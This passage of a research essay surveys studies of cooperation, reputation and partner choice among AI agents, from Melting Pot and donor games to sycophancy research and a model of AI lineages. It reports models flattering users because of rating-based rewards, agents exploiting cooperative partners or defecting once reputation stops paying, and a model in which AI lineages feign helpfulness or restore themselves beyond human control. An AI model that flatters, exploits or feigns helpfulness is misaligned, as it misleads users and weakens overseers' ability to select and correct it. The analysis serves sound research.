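The scoring rule rewarded this. Suppose three agents, two of them from the team, could divide a territory worth 9 points. Sharing equally gives the team a score of 3, while removing the stranger raises it to 4.5. The stranger's reward has zero weight, as an outsider's would under kin selection. Leibo and colleagues had suggested also measuring the background agents' rewards, as a possible sign of how trained agents would affect humans, but the contest did not use those rewards to rank teams.

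Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, estimated the abilities behind the entries' scores. The top entries were more likely to do well in tests that required no prosocial ability, and some lower-scoring entries were better at cooperating. Trivedi and colleagues had similarly profiled eight entries, and the overall winner was the weakest of them at the prisoner's dilemma. They concluded that Melting Pot was still unsolved.

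### Training with more varied partners

Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate only when some of their training partners were unlike themselves. *Bidirectional Distillation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that uses Melting Pot, also relies on varied partners. During training, a random subset of the agents uses a second set of networks. The method alternates between making these networks resemble earlier versions of the learning agents and making them prefer actions the learners avoid. In chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome, agents used to partners that yield would also meet partners that don't.

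Feng and colleagues compared six methods on 25 tests across five games, and their own method did best on 22. When they left out the step that pushes partners away, results in a coordination game dropped substantially. The worst of the six methods scores 0 and the best scores 1, so a score of 1 may be far from the best possible result. An ordinary policy gradient method scored 0.73 to 0.97 in the coin-collecting game.

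Other methods try to infer what kind of partner the agent has. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, have an agent look up similar past behaviour by teammates and opponents, which a second network uses to adjust the agent's weights. They report better results than earlier methods with unseen partners in Melting Pot and two other environments. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) trains an agent to predict what its partner intends. In a two-player mining game, this agent did better than the comparison methods when tested with three background agents it had not trained with.

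These results provide little evidence about reciprocity. In the mining game, two players who dig for gold together both earn more than by digging for iron alone, so each needs to predict the other but neither makes a sacrifice. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can raise its score by exploiting strangers who cooperate. To distinguish reciprocity from exploitation, researchers would have to report what the strangers earned and how the agent responded to their choices.

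### Inferring what a partner values

Tit-for-tat responds only to the last move, so it treats a mistake, a justified refusal and plain selfishness in the same way. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that responds to the partner's apparent values instead. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. With one partner, it chooses the action with the highest value of:

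own payoff + (partner's payoff × probability that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator)

The agent therefore helps when this probability times b exceeds c, which is Hamilton's rule with a belief in place of relatedness. The probability starts at 1/2. If the other possibilities are a selfish player and an unconditional altruist, each starts at 1/4. With b = 3 and c = 1, the agent helps at first because 0.5 × 3 is greater than 1.

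The agent then updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate this with two players, Alice and Bob, who take turns deciding whether to help. Suppose each has a 5% chance of doing the opposite of what they intend. If Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator who has seen nothing else of Alice, he will conclude:

| What happened | Alice is a Bayesian Reciprocator | Alice is selfish | Alice is an altruist |
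|---|---|---|---|
| Bob helped, then Alice helped | 66% | 2% | 33% |
| Bob helped, then Alice refused | 9% | 86% | 5% |
| Bob refused, then Alice refused | 66% | 33% | 2% |
| Bob refused, then Alice helped | 9% | 5% | 86% |

Bob helps next if the first percentage is above 33%. After a mutual refusal he helps, because Alice's refusal was a reasonable response to his own. Two tit-for-tat players would keep refusing. This calculation requires Bob to infer, from the events they both saw, what Alice believes about him.

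The last row shows a less attractive difference from tit-for-tat. Alice helps despite Bob's refusal. Tit-for-tat would return the favour, but Bob concludes that she is probably an altruist, stops valuing her payoff and withholds help. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values the welfare only of players it believes are like itself. The agent takes longer to identify altruists than selfish players, because altruists and Bayesian Reciprocators both begin by cooperating.

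Working with payoffs also lets the agent play games it has never seen. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues generated games with different costs, benefits and options each time, and simulated populations in which players copied successful types. The Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type when pairs met at least three times. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, it also outcompeted tit-for-tat, Pavlov and other fixed strategies in most settings. The fixed strategies stopped cooperating once more than about 10% of actions were mistakes, while the Bayesian Reciprocator kept cooperating at two to three times that error rate.

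The researchers in this study wrote the agents' values by hand instead of having the agents learn them by gradient descent. They also gave each Bayesian Reciprocator a list of possible partners that included every type in the simulation, so it never met a kind of partner it had no model for. Weis and colleagues' networks learned to identify an opponent's strategy during a game, so training can produce at least that part of the ability. It is less clear that training would lead an agent to value its partner's payoff.

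### Cooperation with fixed and changing partners

Direct reciprocity predicts that people will cooperate less with partners they don't expect to meet again. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, use human data that Montero-Porras and colleagues published in 2022. Over 100 rounds, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners changed. The payoffs were equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1.

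Gao and Raffo gave the same game to five small open models without naming it. They told each model to act as a human decision-maker and maximise its total points. Most cooperated heavily whether their partner stayed the same or changed. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, Gemma 7B in 93% of rounds with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones, and Falcon 7B in more than 87% either way. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi Mini rising from 28% to 50%.

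An agent reciprocates only if it cooperates more after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. Qwen's results can't show whether it does this, because it earned the full 300 points for mutual cooperation, so its partner never defected. If the partner had defected, Qwen might have retaliated or kept cooperating regardless. It may not even have had a cooperative tendency. Cooperating meant choosing "Blue", the option the prompt listed first, so a model that always picks the first option would have made the same choices.

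Phi Mini may have reciprocated more than the headline figures suggest. In this game, a player who cooperates with probability p, and whose partner cooperates with probability q, earns 1 + 3q − p points per round on average. Phi Mini earned 177 points with its fixed partner and 248 with changing ones, so its partners must have cooperated about 35% and 66% of the time, respectively. Its extra cooperation with changing partners could have been a response to their more cooperative play.

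The comparison between conditions is also weak. In the changing-partner condition, the model that remembered earlier rounds played against one without memory. Gao and Raffo did no significance tests and list repeated runs as future work. A better test would have the partner defect at times fixed in advance and compare the model's next moves with and without the prospect of meeting that partner again.

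### Partners who cannot repay or retaliate

Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to give its partner b, and the partner can return help worth d to the agent. In a long game with a partner who reliably returns favours, helping benefits the agent if d is greater than 1. This condition doesn't depend on b, so it doesn't matter how much the partner needs the help.

Opponent shaping doesn't change this. In the earlier LOLA example, the term that pushed an agent to reciprocate was proportional to the value of its partner's cooperation, so it vanishes when d = 0. Only the ordinary gradient remains, and it pushes the agent away from helping. An agent might still help a partner that can't repay if that partner could do harm, or if others who can repay were watching.

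In 1751, the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or to make us suffer for angering them. He concluded that justice, in the strict sense, would place no limits on how we treated them, although humanity would still require us to treat them gently. Hume therefore thought that people would still have a reason to be kind to the weak, but that it had to come from something other than mutual restraint.

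One reply is that human reciprocity became a general disposition that persists where it brings no return. Our ancestors often couldn't tell whether they would meet a stranger again. By the earlier arithmetic for a 0.9 chance of another round, opening with help brings 20 instead of 3 if a long relationship follows, and loses 1 if the two never meet again. Helping every such stranger is therefore better on average if more than 1 in 18 meetings lead to a long relationship. Selection could then have favoured emotions that respond to people in general, and these could still prompt people to help someone who can't return the help.

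The human figures for changing partners only partly fit this reply. Cooperation fell by about half, so people were responding to the prospect of repayment, but more than a quarter of choices were still cooperative. Uncertainty also explains kindness to strangers better than kindness to people who obviously can't repay it, such as the dying. Kin selection might explain some of that kindness instead, since humans evolved to care for helpless infants.

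An agent would acquire such a disposition only if its training left a similar gap. If an agent trains on its own reward and some of its partners can never repay, helping them lowers its reward by c each time, so it will learn to recognise them and refuse. If it never meets such partners in training, its behaviour towards them depends on how its habits generalise.

Whether reciprocity extends to weaker partners depends on its type. Tit-for-tat can't tell a partner who is unable to help from one who is unwilling, so it stops helping after one round. A partner with no choices gives a Bayesian Reciprocator no evidence of its values, so the agent's probability that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator stays at 1/2. The agent then goes on helping as long as b is more than twice c. But if it has reason to think the partner is a different kind of being, that probability may start near zero.

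| Agent | Partner returns help | Partner could help but refuses | Partner is unable to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Tit-for-tat | Helps | Stops | Stops |
| Helps only for expected repayment | Helps | Stops | Never helps |
| Bayesian Reciprocator | Helps | Stops | Helps if b > 2c |

Researchers could look for a disposition to help that outlasts its usefulness by training an agent only with partners who can repay, fixing its weights, and testing it with each type of partner in the table. An agent with this disposition should keep helping partners who can't respond, even after it correctly predicts that they never will, and should give up more to help them when they need more. It should also stop helping partners who refuse to repay, since otherwise it might just be cooperating by habit. With a language model, researchers should run the same tests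 on a copy from before the reciprocity training, because the model may have learned to help the weak from human text.

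## Reputation and cooperation norms among language model agents

Helping someone who can't return the favour may still benefit the helper if others hear about it. In 1987 the biologist Richard Alexander proposed that this effect, called indirect reciprocity, was important in the evolution of large-scale human cooperation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled it mathematically in 1998. Unlike direct reciprocity, it does not require the same two individuals to meet again, but their later partners must learn how each has behaved.

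### When a good reputation is worth its cost

Suppose members of a population meet in random pairs and take turns as donor and recipient. A donor can give up c so that the recipient gains b. Donors help unless they know that the recipient refused to help someone last time, and q is the chance that they know.

A player who always helps pays c as a donor and receives b as a recipient. A player who never helps pays nothing and receives b only from donors who haven't heard, which happens with probability 1 − q. Helping is therefore better if

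b − c > (1 − q)b

which simplifies to qb > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, q must exceed 1/3. If donors know half the time, a helper earns 2 for each turn in both roles and a refuser earns 1.5. If they know a fifth of the time, the refuser earns 2.4 and does better.

This way of judging people, called image scoring, is based only on a donor's own act, so it can penalize people for punishing cheats. Suppose Ben cheats by refusing to help someone who deserved it. Ana knows this and refuses to help Ben. Carla sees only that Ana refused someone, so she refuses to help Ana. Ana saved 1 by refusing Ben but lost 3 when Carla refused her, so she would have done better by helping him. If people in Ana's position respond to that incentive, nobody punishes cheats and cheating becomes worthwhile.

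The remedy is to consider whom the donor refused. If Carla knows that Ben was in bad standing when Ana refused him, she can treat the refusal as justified and help Ana. In the 2000s Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight rules that can keep cooperation stable, all of which excuse justified refusals. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), Pires, Samson and colleagues compared four rules, including two of those eight, simple standing and stern judging. They simulated a population of 100 in which everyone shared the same opinion of each player and the recipient's benefit (b) was five times what the donor gave up (c).

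| Rule | Helping the good | Refusing the good | Helping the bad | Refusing the bad | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Shunning does worst because players end up in bad standing just by meeting someone in bad standing. Stern judging depends heavily on shared opinions. If half the population thinks Ben is good, that half will condemn Ana for refusing to help him. When Pires and colleagues let each player form private opinions, cooperation fell almost to zero under a rule close to stern judging but held up better under a rule close to image scoring.

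### Donor games over several generations

Language models can read about an agent's past behaviour and write down rules for responding to it, so researchers have begun to look for indirect reciprocity among them. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment. Twelve agents running on the same model each started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, a donor chose how much to give up, and the recipient received twice that amount. No pair met twice. The donor saw what share the recipient had given in the previous round, what share the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

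The researchers prompted agents to maximise their own units. After each game, the richer half survived and six new agents replaced the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. The researchers ran this process for ten generations, five times per model.

Only the agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably became richer over the generations. In each model's best run, the average share donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.23% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. The Claude agents built up cooperation in the three runs where the first generation donated 50% to 54% on average, but not in the two where it donated 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold for initial donations, though five runs are too few to locate one.

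When donors could see only the recipient's last act, cooperation increased less among the Claude agents, and Gemini's gains disappeared. We would expect this if the agents needed to know whether a refusal was justified. However, the longer record also gave them more information about how generous the whole population was, which alone might explain the difference.

Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. The Claude agents ended up richer on average, though they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The Gemini agents punished in 14.29% and ended up much poorer.

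It is unclear how much of the Claude result came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so generosity might have risen even if survival had been random. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested random survival in a different setting in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Their agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, differed only in their prompts, and solved arithmetic problems in a market that fined wrong answers. When rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts replaced those of bankrupt agents, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When the researchers instead removed agents at random and copied random survivors, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was about half as large as the rise under selection, though it was not statistically significant over ten runs. A donor game with the same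 control would show whether selection favours generosity or the model writes more generous strategies each generation regardless.

### Gossip among newer models

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the automatic record with gossip. After each donation or refusal, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five graded tones. Again, no pair met twice. The game had no fixed end, and the prompts told agents to pursue their own long-term interest. Most of the eight models dated from 2025.

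| Model | Donors who helped, without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip also protected the group from cheats. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never helped, the others helped it less and less as complaints accumulated. In a harder test, two agents refused to help anyone, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than these two because they checked gossip against their own experience.

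*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with other ways of supporting cooperation, using six recent models and four social dilemmas. In one-off games without any support, all six models always defected. The most effective supports were contracts, in which players agree on payments that depend on what each does, and mediation, in which players can let a third party choose for them. So reputation can work, but agents that can make enforceable agreements need it less.

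Other results suggest that reputation may do little to change agents' behavior. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), groups of four agents, running on older, mostly small models, played a public goods game for 20 rounds. In some versions, agents rated one another, and the ratings influenced who grouped with whom. Agents that contributed less got worse ratings and weaker ties, as intended, but they barely increased their contributions. Group discussion corrected them several times as strongly as ratings did (estimated effects of 0.390 and 0.068). Asking agents each round what others typically give, and what they ought to give, raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 points out of 10.

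Muralidharan and colleagues argue that groups can reach the same level of cooperation through shared expectations, strategy or imitation, but that their response to disruption would depend on which of these produced it. For example, a population that had only imitated a few generous agents might just as easily imitate selfish newcomers. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that cooperation declines in this way when users copy whichever set-ups earn their peers the most. In three social dilemmas with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, larger groups ended up mostly selfish and poor.

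### How a population settles on a convention

Gossip works only if agents agree on what it means. When Zhu and colleagues let agents send only a 1 or a 0, without saying which meant approval, cooperation dropped sharply. In principle, a population could come to agree on the meaning on its own, much as people do with words.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how social conventions form among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. In each interaction, two of 24 agents picked a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five interactions, and the prompt never mentioned a wider population. The whole population still came to use the same letter, at a similar speed with every model except Llama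 2.

The resulting convention can be biased even if the agents have no initial preference. Given a choice between Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents without memories chose M 50.8% of the time, consistent with chance. By their third interaction, the agents chose M 56.3% of the time, because they responded differently to equivalent histories with the letters swapped. M's advantage grew as agents met others who had already settled on it.

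Ashery and colleagues then added "committed" agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert everyone else depended on the model and the letter, ranging from 2% with Llama 3, or about one agent in 48, to 67% with Llama 2. A similar experiment with people had found a tipping point of around 25%.

An agent gives up nothing by matching its partner's letter, so these conventions involve no altruism. But if agents came to agree in the same way on whom to treat as in good standing, a few stubborn agents might be able to change that too.

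### Norms in prompts and norms in weights

The language models' weights never changed in these experiments. In Vallinder and Hughes' experiment, the norm consisted of sentences that surviving agents passed on to newcomers. In Ashery and colleagues' experiment, it consisted of five remembered interactions. An agent that starts without such sentences or memories has only the habits its model acquired in training, including any learned from human text.

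These norms would become part of training if a developer used the transcripts as training data or turned reputation into a reward. A model trained to imitate all the transcripts would learn to help about as often as the agents in them had. If the developer kept only the transcripts of the richest agents, the effect would depend on whether the group rewarded generosity. The survivors tended to be the more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run but in only two of the best GPT-4o run, so selecting the richest agents' transcripts would probably have taught GPT-4o to give less.

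Training each agent on its own reward has a different problem, which Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) studied with small networks in *The Reciprocity Gradient*. An agent that helps loses reward immediately, whereas the gain from a better reputation depends on what the recipient reports and how later donors react. Ordinary training methods have to detect that gain among all the other variation in reward. In the hardest test, agents trained with the ordinary methods the paper examined learned to give almost nothing.

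Their own method trains the agent to predict, from public behaviour alone, how others give and what they report. It then calculates the gradient through these predictions, so that each act gets credit for the help it later brings. This agent earned 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. When each pair met only once, so that reputation was the only incentive, it earned 79%. It still gave different amounts to different recipients, but its reports became uninformative because they gave everyone the same verdict.

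The result shows that training can adapt an agent to an existing norm, but not that learners can create one, because only one agent was learning and the others followed fixed rules. According to Lin and colleagues, Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues found in 2021 that agents learning with public reputations did not start cooperating unless the population included some fixed-strategy agents or the learners received an additional reward. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses additional rewards. Its agents learn to rate one another, and the ratings change the rewards they train on, which increased cooperation among neighbours in simulated games. All of these learners were small networks built for particular games, not language models.

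### Whether people would have any standing

Indirect reciprocity could protect people who have nothing to offer an AI agent if other agents judged refusing a person as harshly as refusing an agent in good standing. An agent that refuses saves c = 1 but loses b = 3 if its next donor has heard about the refusal. If q is the probability that the donor has heard, the agent does better by helping when q is above 1/3, even if the person never repays it.

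This protection works only if the agents' rule counts acts towards people and someone reports those acts. In Zhu and colleagues' game the recipient posts the gossip, so a person without access to the channel could not complain. If nobody else reported what happened to that person, q would be zero for acts towards them, and an agent would always do better by refusing to help.

A person's own standing would also matter. Under simple standing, someone who only asks for help never refuses anyone, so they keep whatever standing newcomers receive. If agents instead required a record of helping, that person would never build one. None of the donor games included people, so they don't show which rule agents would apply.

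The nearest evidence comes from Pires and colleagues, who asked 21 models to judge people in 43,200 short scenarios. In each, one person helped or refused another, and the model knew its own earlier opinion of the recipient. Nearly all the models approved of helping someone in good standing and disapproved of refusing them, but they differed on how to judge refusing someone in bad standing. Many earlier models were close to image scoring, newer ones tended to be closer to simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B was close to stern judging.

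The verdicts of nearly all the models varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, and varied more with the context. Someone's standing could therefore depend on their name. It could also depend on which company's model they dealt with, and that kind of disagreement undermined stern judging in the simulations.

### The four tests

Donors in these games gave up points, but the points never affected a language model's weights, so they reinforced no behavior. Lin and colleagues' method reinforces help that requires a sacrifice, because it credits the donor with the later return.

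The evidence suggests that language model agents cooperate mostly for strategic reasons. When Zhu and colleagues set a known number of rounds, so that reputation eventually lost its value, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even when agents could gossip. Some chat models kept helping, which might reflect kindness or a failure to think ahead. Affonso found a similar pattern in games with a single partner, where Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine but never in the tenth and last. In a prisoner's dilemma against partners who followed the stern judging norm, Lin and colleagues' agent learned to exploit those in good standing. However, Zhu and colleagues had told their agents to be self-interested, so even a kind model might have acted strategically to follow its instructions. A fairer test would leave out that instruction and compare how a model treats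 a recipient when others will hear about it and when it can verify that nobody will.

People would benefit only if agents counted and reported how other agents treated people, and the condition qb > c does not require this. A developer could write such a rule into every agent's prompt, but the protection would then come from the developer's choice.

How long a norm lasts depends on where it is stored. Ashery and colleagues' populations kept a convention indefinitely once every agent had settled on it, but a single agent would forget it after five interactions with agents that used another. Norms in prompts can also disappear as a side effect of selection for something else. In another of Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, agents paid for each token they produced and wrong answers cost nothing. Their accuracy fell from 37% to 10% because the prompts that saved tokens also discouraged working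 through the problem. If weighing a recipient's history took extra tokens, the same pressure could weaken a norm of justified refusal.

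## Users choosing between AI assistants as partner choice

The donor games included no people, but people choose between AI assistants, and someone who dislikes one can switch to another. This is partner choice, and biologists have worked out when it makes the chosen party generous.

### Competing to be chosen

Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological Markets*, illustrated the idea with two invented animals. A snake guards its eggs in a desert nest, and a shadowbird that lays in the same nest shades both clutches with its tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. A bird that gets a place in a nest has six eggs, minus one if it grows a short tail or three if it grows a long one. If only one bird is available, the snake does better to accept it whatever its tail length, so selection favours short tails.

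If two birds apply for one nest, the snake takes the one with the longer tail and picks at random if they are equal. A bird's average payoff in eggs is then:

| | Rival has a short tail | Rival has a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Short tail | 2 | −1 |
| Long tail | 3 | 0 |

These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1, where growing a short tail counts as cooperating. Both birds grow long tails and average 0 instead of 2. As a result, six of the snake's eggs survive instead of four.

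This outcome requires more applicants than places and an easy way to compare them. When comparing is hard, Noë and Hammerstein's model has a second stable outcome, in which choosers accept anyone and applicants offer little. The model also leaves out cheating.

Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger fish, their clients, on coral reefs. They prefer the clients' protective mucus, though, and can cheat by biting it off, which makes the client jolt. Clients that visit several cleaning stations then swim to another one, while clients with only one station chase the cleaner. According to *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force*, clients with a choice usually don't queue and don't return if a cleaner ignores them. Cleaners give these clients better service. Scientific American's *Good cleaners* reports that cleaners also bite less when another potential client is watching.

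An easier way for cleaners to keep clients is to stroke them with their fins. Soares (2012), in *The cleaning goby mutualism*, describes cleaners doing this to clients that are about to leave, and suggests that it may let the cleaners eat more mucus than clients would otherwise accept.

### How people choose AI models

Users switch between AI assistants much as roaming client fish switch between cleaning stations, and companies choose which models to release or retire. These choices only determine which finished models people use, whereas ratings change a model's weights when developers use them in preference training.

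Users, companies and raters can choose an assistant only by what they can observe. *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) describes a squid that hides its silhouette with light from bacteria in its body. The squid can observe the benefit directly, because it senses the light and gets rid of bacteria that stay dark. Someone reading an assistant's reply often can't tell whether it is good for them, so they may prefer a flattering one. A client fish jolts as soon as a cleaner fish bites it, whereas flattery usually makes a user feel better.

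### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is the usual term for such flattery and excessive agreement.

Users' approval influenced the update at two points. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, OpenAI also let a small number of users try the finished model, and they liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it on 28 April. *30th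 April 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A small change in the weight of users' ratings can reverse what training reinforces. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 and a flattering one 0.7, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9 on average. If ratings make up 40% of the reward, the candid reply earns 0.80 and the flattering one 0.78. At 50%, they earn 0.75 and 0.80, and the policy gradient starts to favour flattery.

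### How strongly people favour flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In a second study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again.

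In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, all unlabelled, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging assistant more often mentioned objective advice. Other users dislike flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes ChatGPT users who had stopped trusting its judgement because it agreed with everything.

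The ratings that developers train on favour agreement less than these studies might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of people's comparisons between replies. Anthropic's HH-RLHF uses paid crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena collects votes from its users, and Community Alignment samples people in five countries. A separate language model scored how much each reply agreed with the user.

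| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less | More minus less, where the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right. However, the Chatbot Arena result for invalid claims shows that voters can reward agreement even when it does damage, although raters in Community Alignment did not.

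Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, without further training.

### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a slower kind of choice, in which people influence which AI systems multiply. They treat the copies of one model family as a lineage. Copies earn resources that go toward making more copies in the next cycle of training and deployment. A copy can instead use a share c of those resources to provide a service to people, which they call aligned behaviour.

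Making people better off does not by itself repay a lineage, since a thriving human population can support every lineage, including those that did nothing for it. Selection favours helping only if people give more back to the copies that helped. Let s be the chance that people reciprocate towards a copy that helped, and 1 − s the chance that they do so towards one that didn't. Lo and Zhao call s the targeting accuracy. Suppose reciprocation brings a reward worth B times a copy's normal resources. Helping then pays if

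sB − c > (1 − s)B

which simplifies to rB > c, where r = 2s − 1. This is Hamilton's rule with the accuracy of human targeting in place of relatedness. With c = 0.1, B must exceed 0.1 if targeting is perfect, 0.125 if s is 0.9 and 0.5 if s is 0.6. If s is 1/2, no reward is large enough.

Helping can pay even without rewards in normal times, because copies that share weights and infrastructure can fail together. Suppose such a failure occurs with probability p in each cycle, and people then mostly restore copies that helped. A lineage that never helps grows fastest between failures but recovers worst from them. Since growth compounds, one disastrous cycle can outweigh many good ones. The favoured share of helpful copies in a lineage is

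f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The ratio hA/hH compares the lineage's ability to restore its own copies with people's ability to restore them. The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance. The formula subtracts the restoration that people mistakenly give to unhelpful copies and the restoration that the lineage can do by itself.

With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, two of the values Lo and Zhao use, the formula gives:

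| Targeting accuracy (s) | Share of copies that help, if the lineage can't restore itself | hA/hH at which helping disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 15% | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 8% | 0.06 |
| 0.85 | 0% | none needed |

Helping requires s to exceed [(1 − p)c + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p], which is about 0.855 here, even if the lineage depends entirely on people. Perfect targeting is also not enough once hA/hH reaches p/[(1 − p)c], or about 0.20. A lineage could reach that limit by investing in its own recovery, or just by growing if people's capacity to restore copies is fixed.

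Accurate targeting may not last on the human side either. Checking which systems really helped takes time and money, while everyone benefits if AI systems behave better. If careful people get no extra benefit, they always do worse than careless ones, and Lo and Zhao show that selection then eliminates them. If they keep some of the benefit for themselves, targeting can survive, but only if enough people already do it. Otherwise targeting is too inaccurate for any lineage to help, and there is no benefit to keep.

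### Whether the assumptions hold

Lo and Zhao assume that s is never below 1/2, meaning that people's responses are at worst indiscriminate. The studies of flattery cast doubt on this. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the sycophantic assistant more often than the other two combined. If choices like these decided which systems people restored, and flattery displaced real help, r would be negative and people would be selecting against the lineages that served them best.

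Companies and regulators might target better than individual users do. OpenAI withdrew its update even though test users had liked it, but only after releasing it to everyone.

Flattery also takes little effort. Lo and Zhao consider a version in which people restrict systems they judge unhelpful, and a lineage can spend resources on looking helpful without being so. If helping takes 10% of a lineage's resources, looking helpful takes 15%, and people misjudge one copy in ten, real help wins only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56% of a copy's growth. Stronger penalties favour pretence, because people sometimes penalise helpful copies by mistake. If looking helpful takes less than 10%, pretence beats real help at every penalty.

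The insurance argument depends on copies of a model acting independently, so that some help and others don't, but copies with the same weights may behave alike. Lo and Zhao work out the extreme case, in which all of a lineage's copies do the same thing in each cycle. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, their formula then requires a targeting accuracy above 99.4%. Even with perfect targeting, help disappears once the lineage can restore itself about 0.6% as well as people can.

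Nobody knows how often failures that threaten a whole lineage occur, and Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They tested 400,000 combinations of plausible values to see whether selection would favour enough help for the human population to survive as AI grows. It did in 2.4% of them, or 36.4% when people also gave a reward of B = 0.2. They warn against reading these percentages as probabilities.

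Selection of this kind is also slow. In their simulations of what happens once people stop controlling which systems spread, the population took a median of 600 to 2,200 cycles to come close to the favoured share, or 150 to 550 years if a cycle lasts three months. Gradient descent changed GPT-4o's manner in a single update, so developers' choices about rewards will probably matter much sooner.

### Partner choice and the four tests

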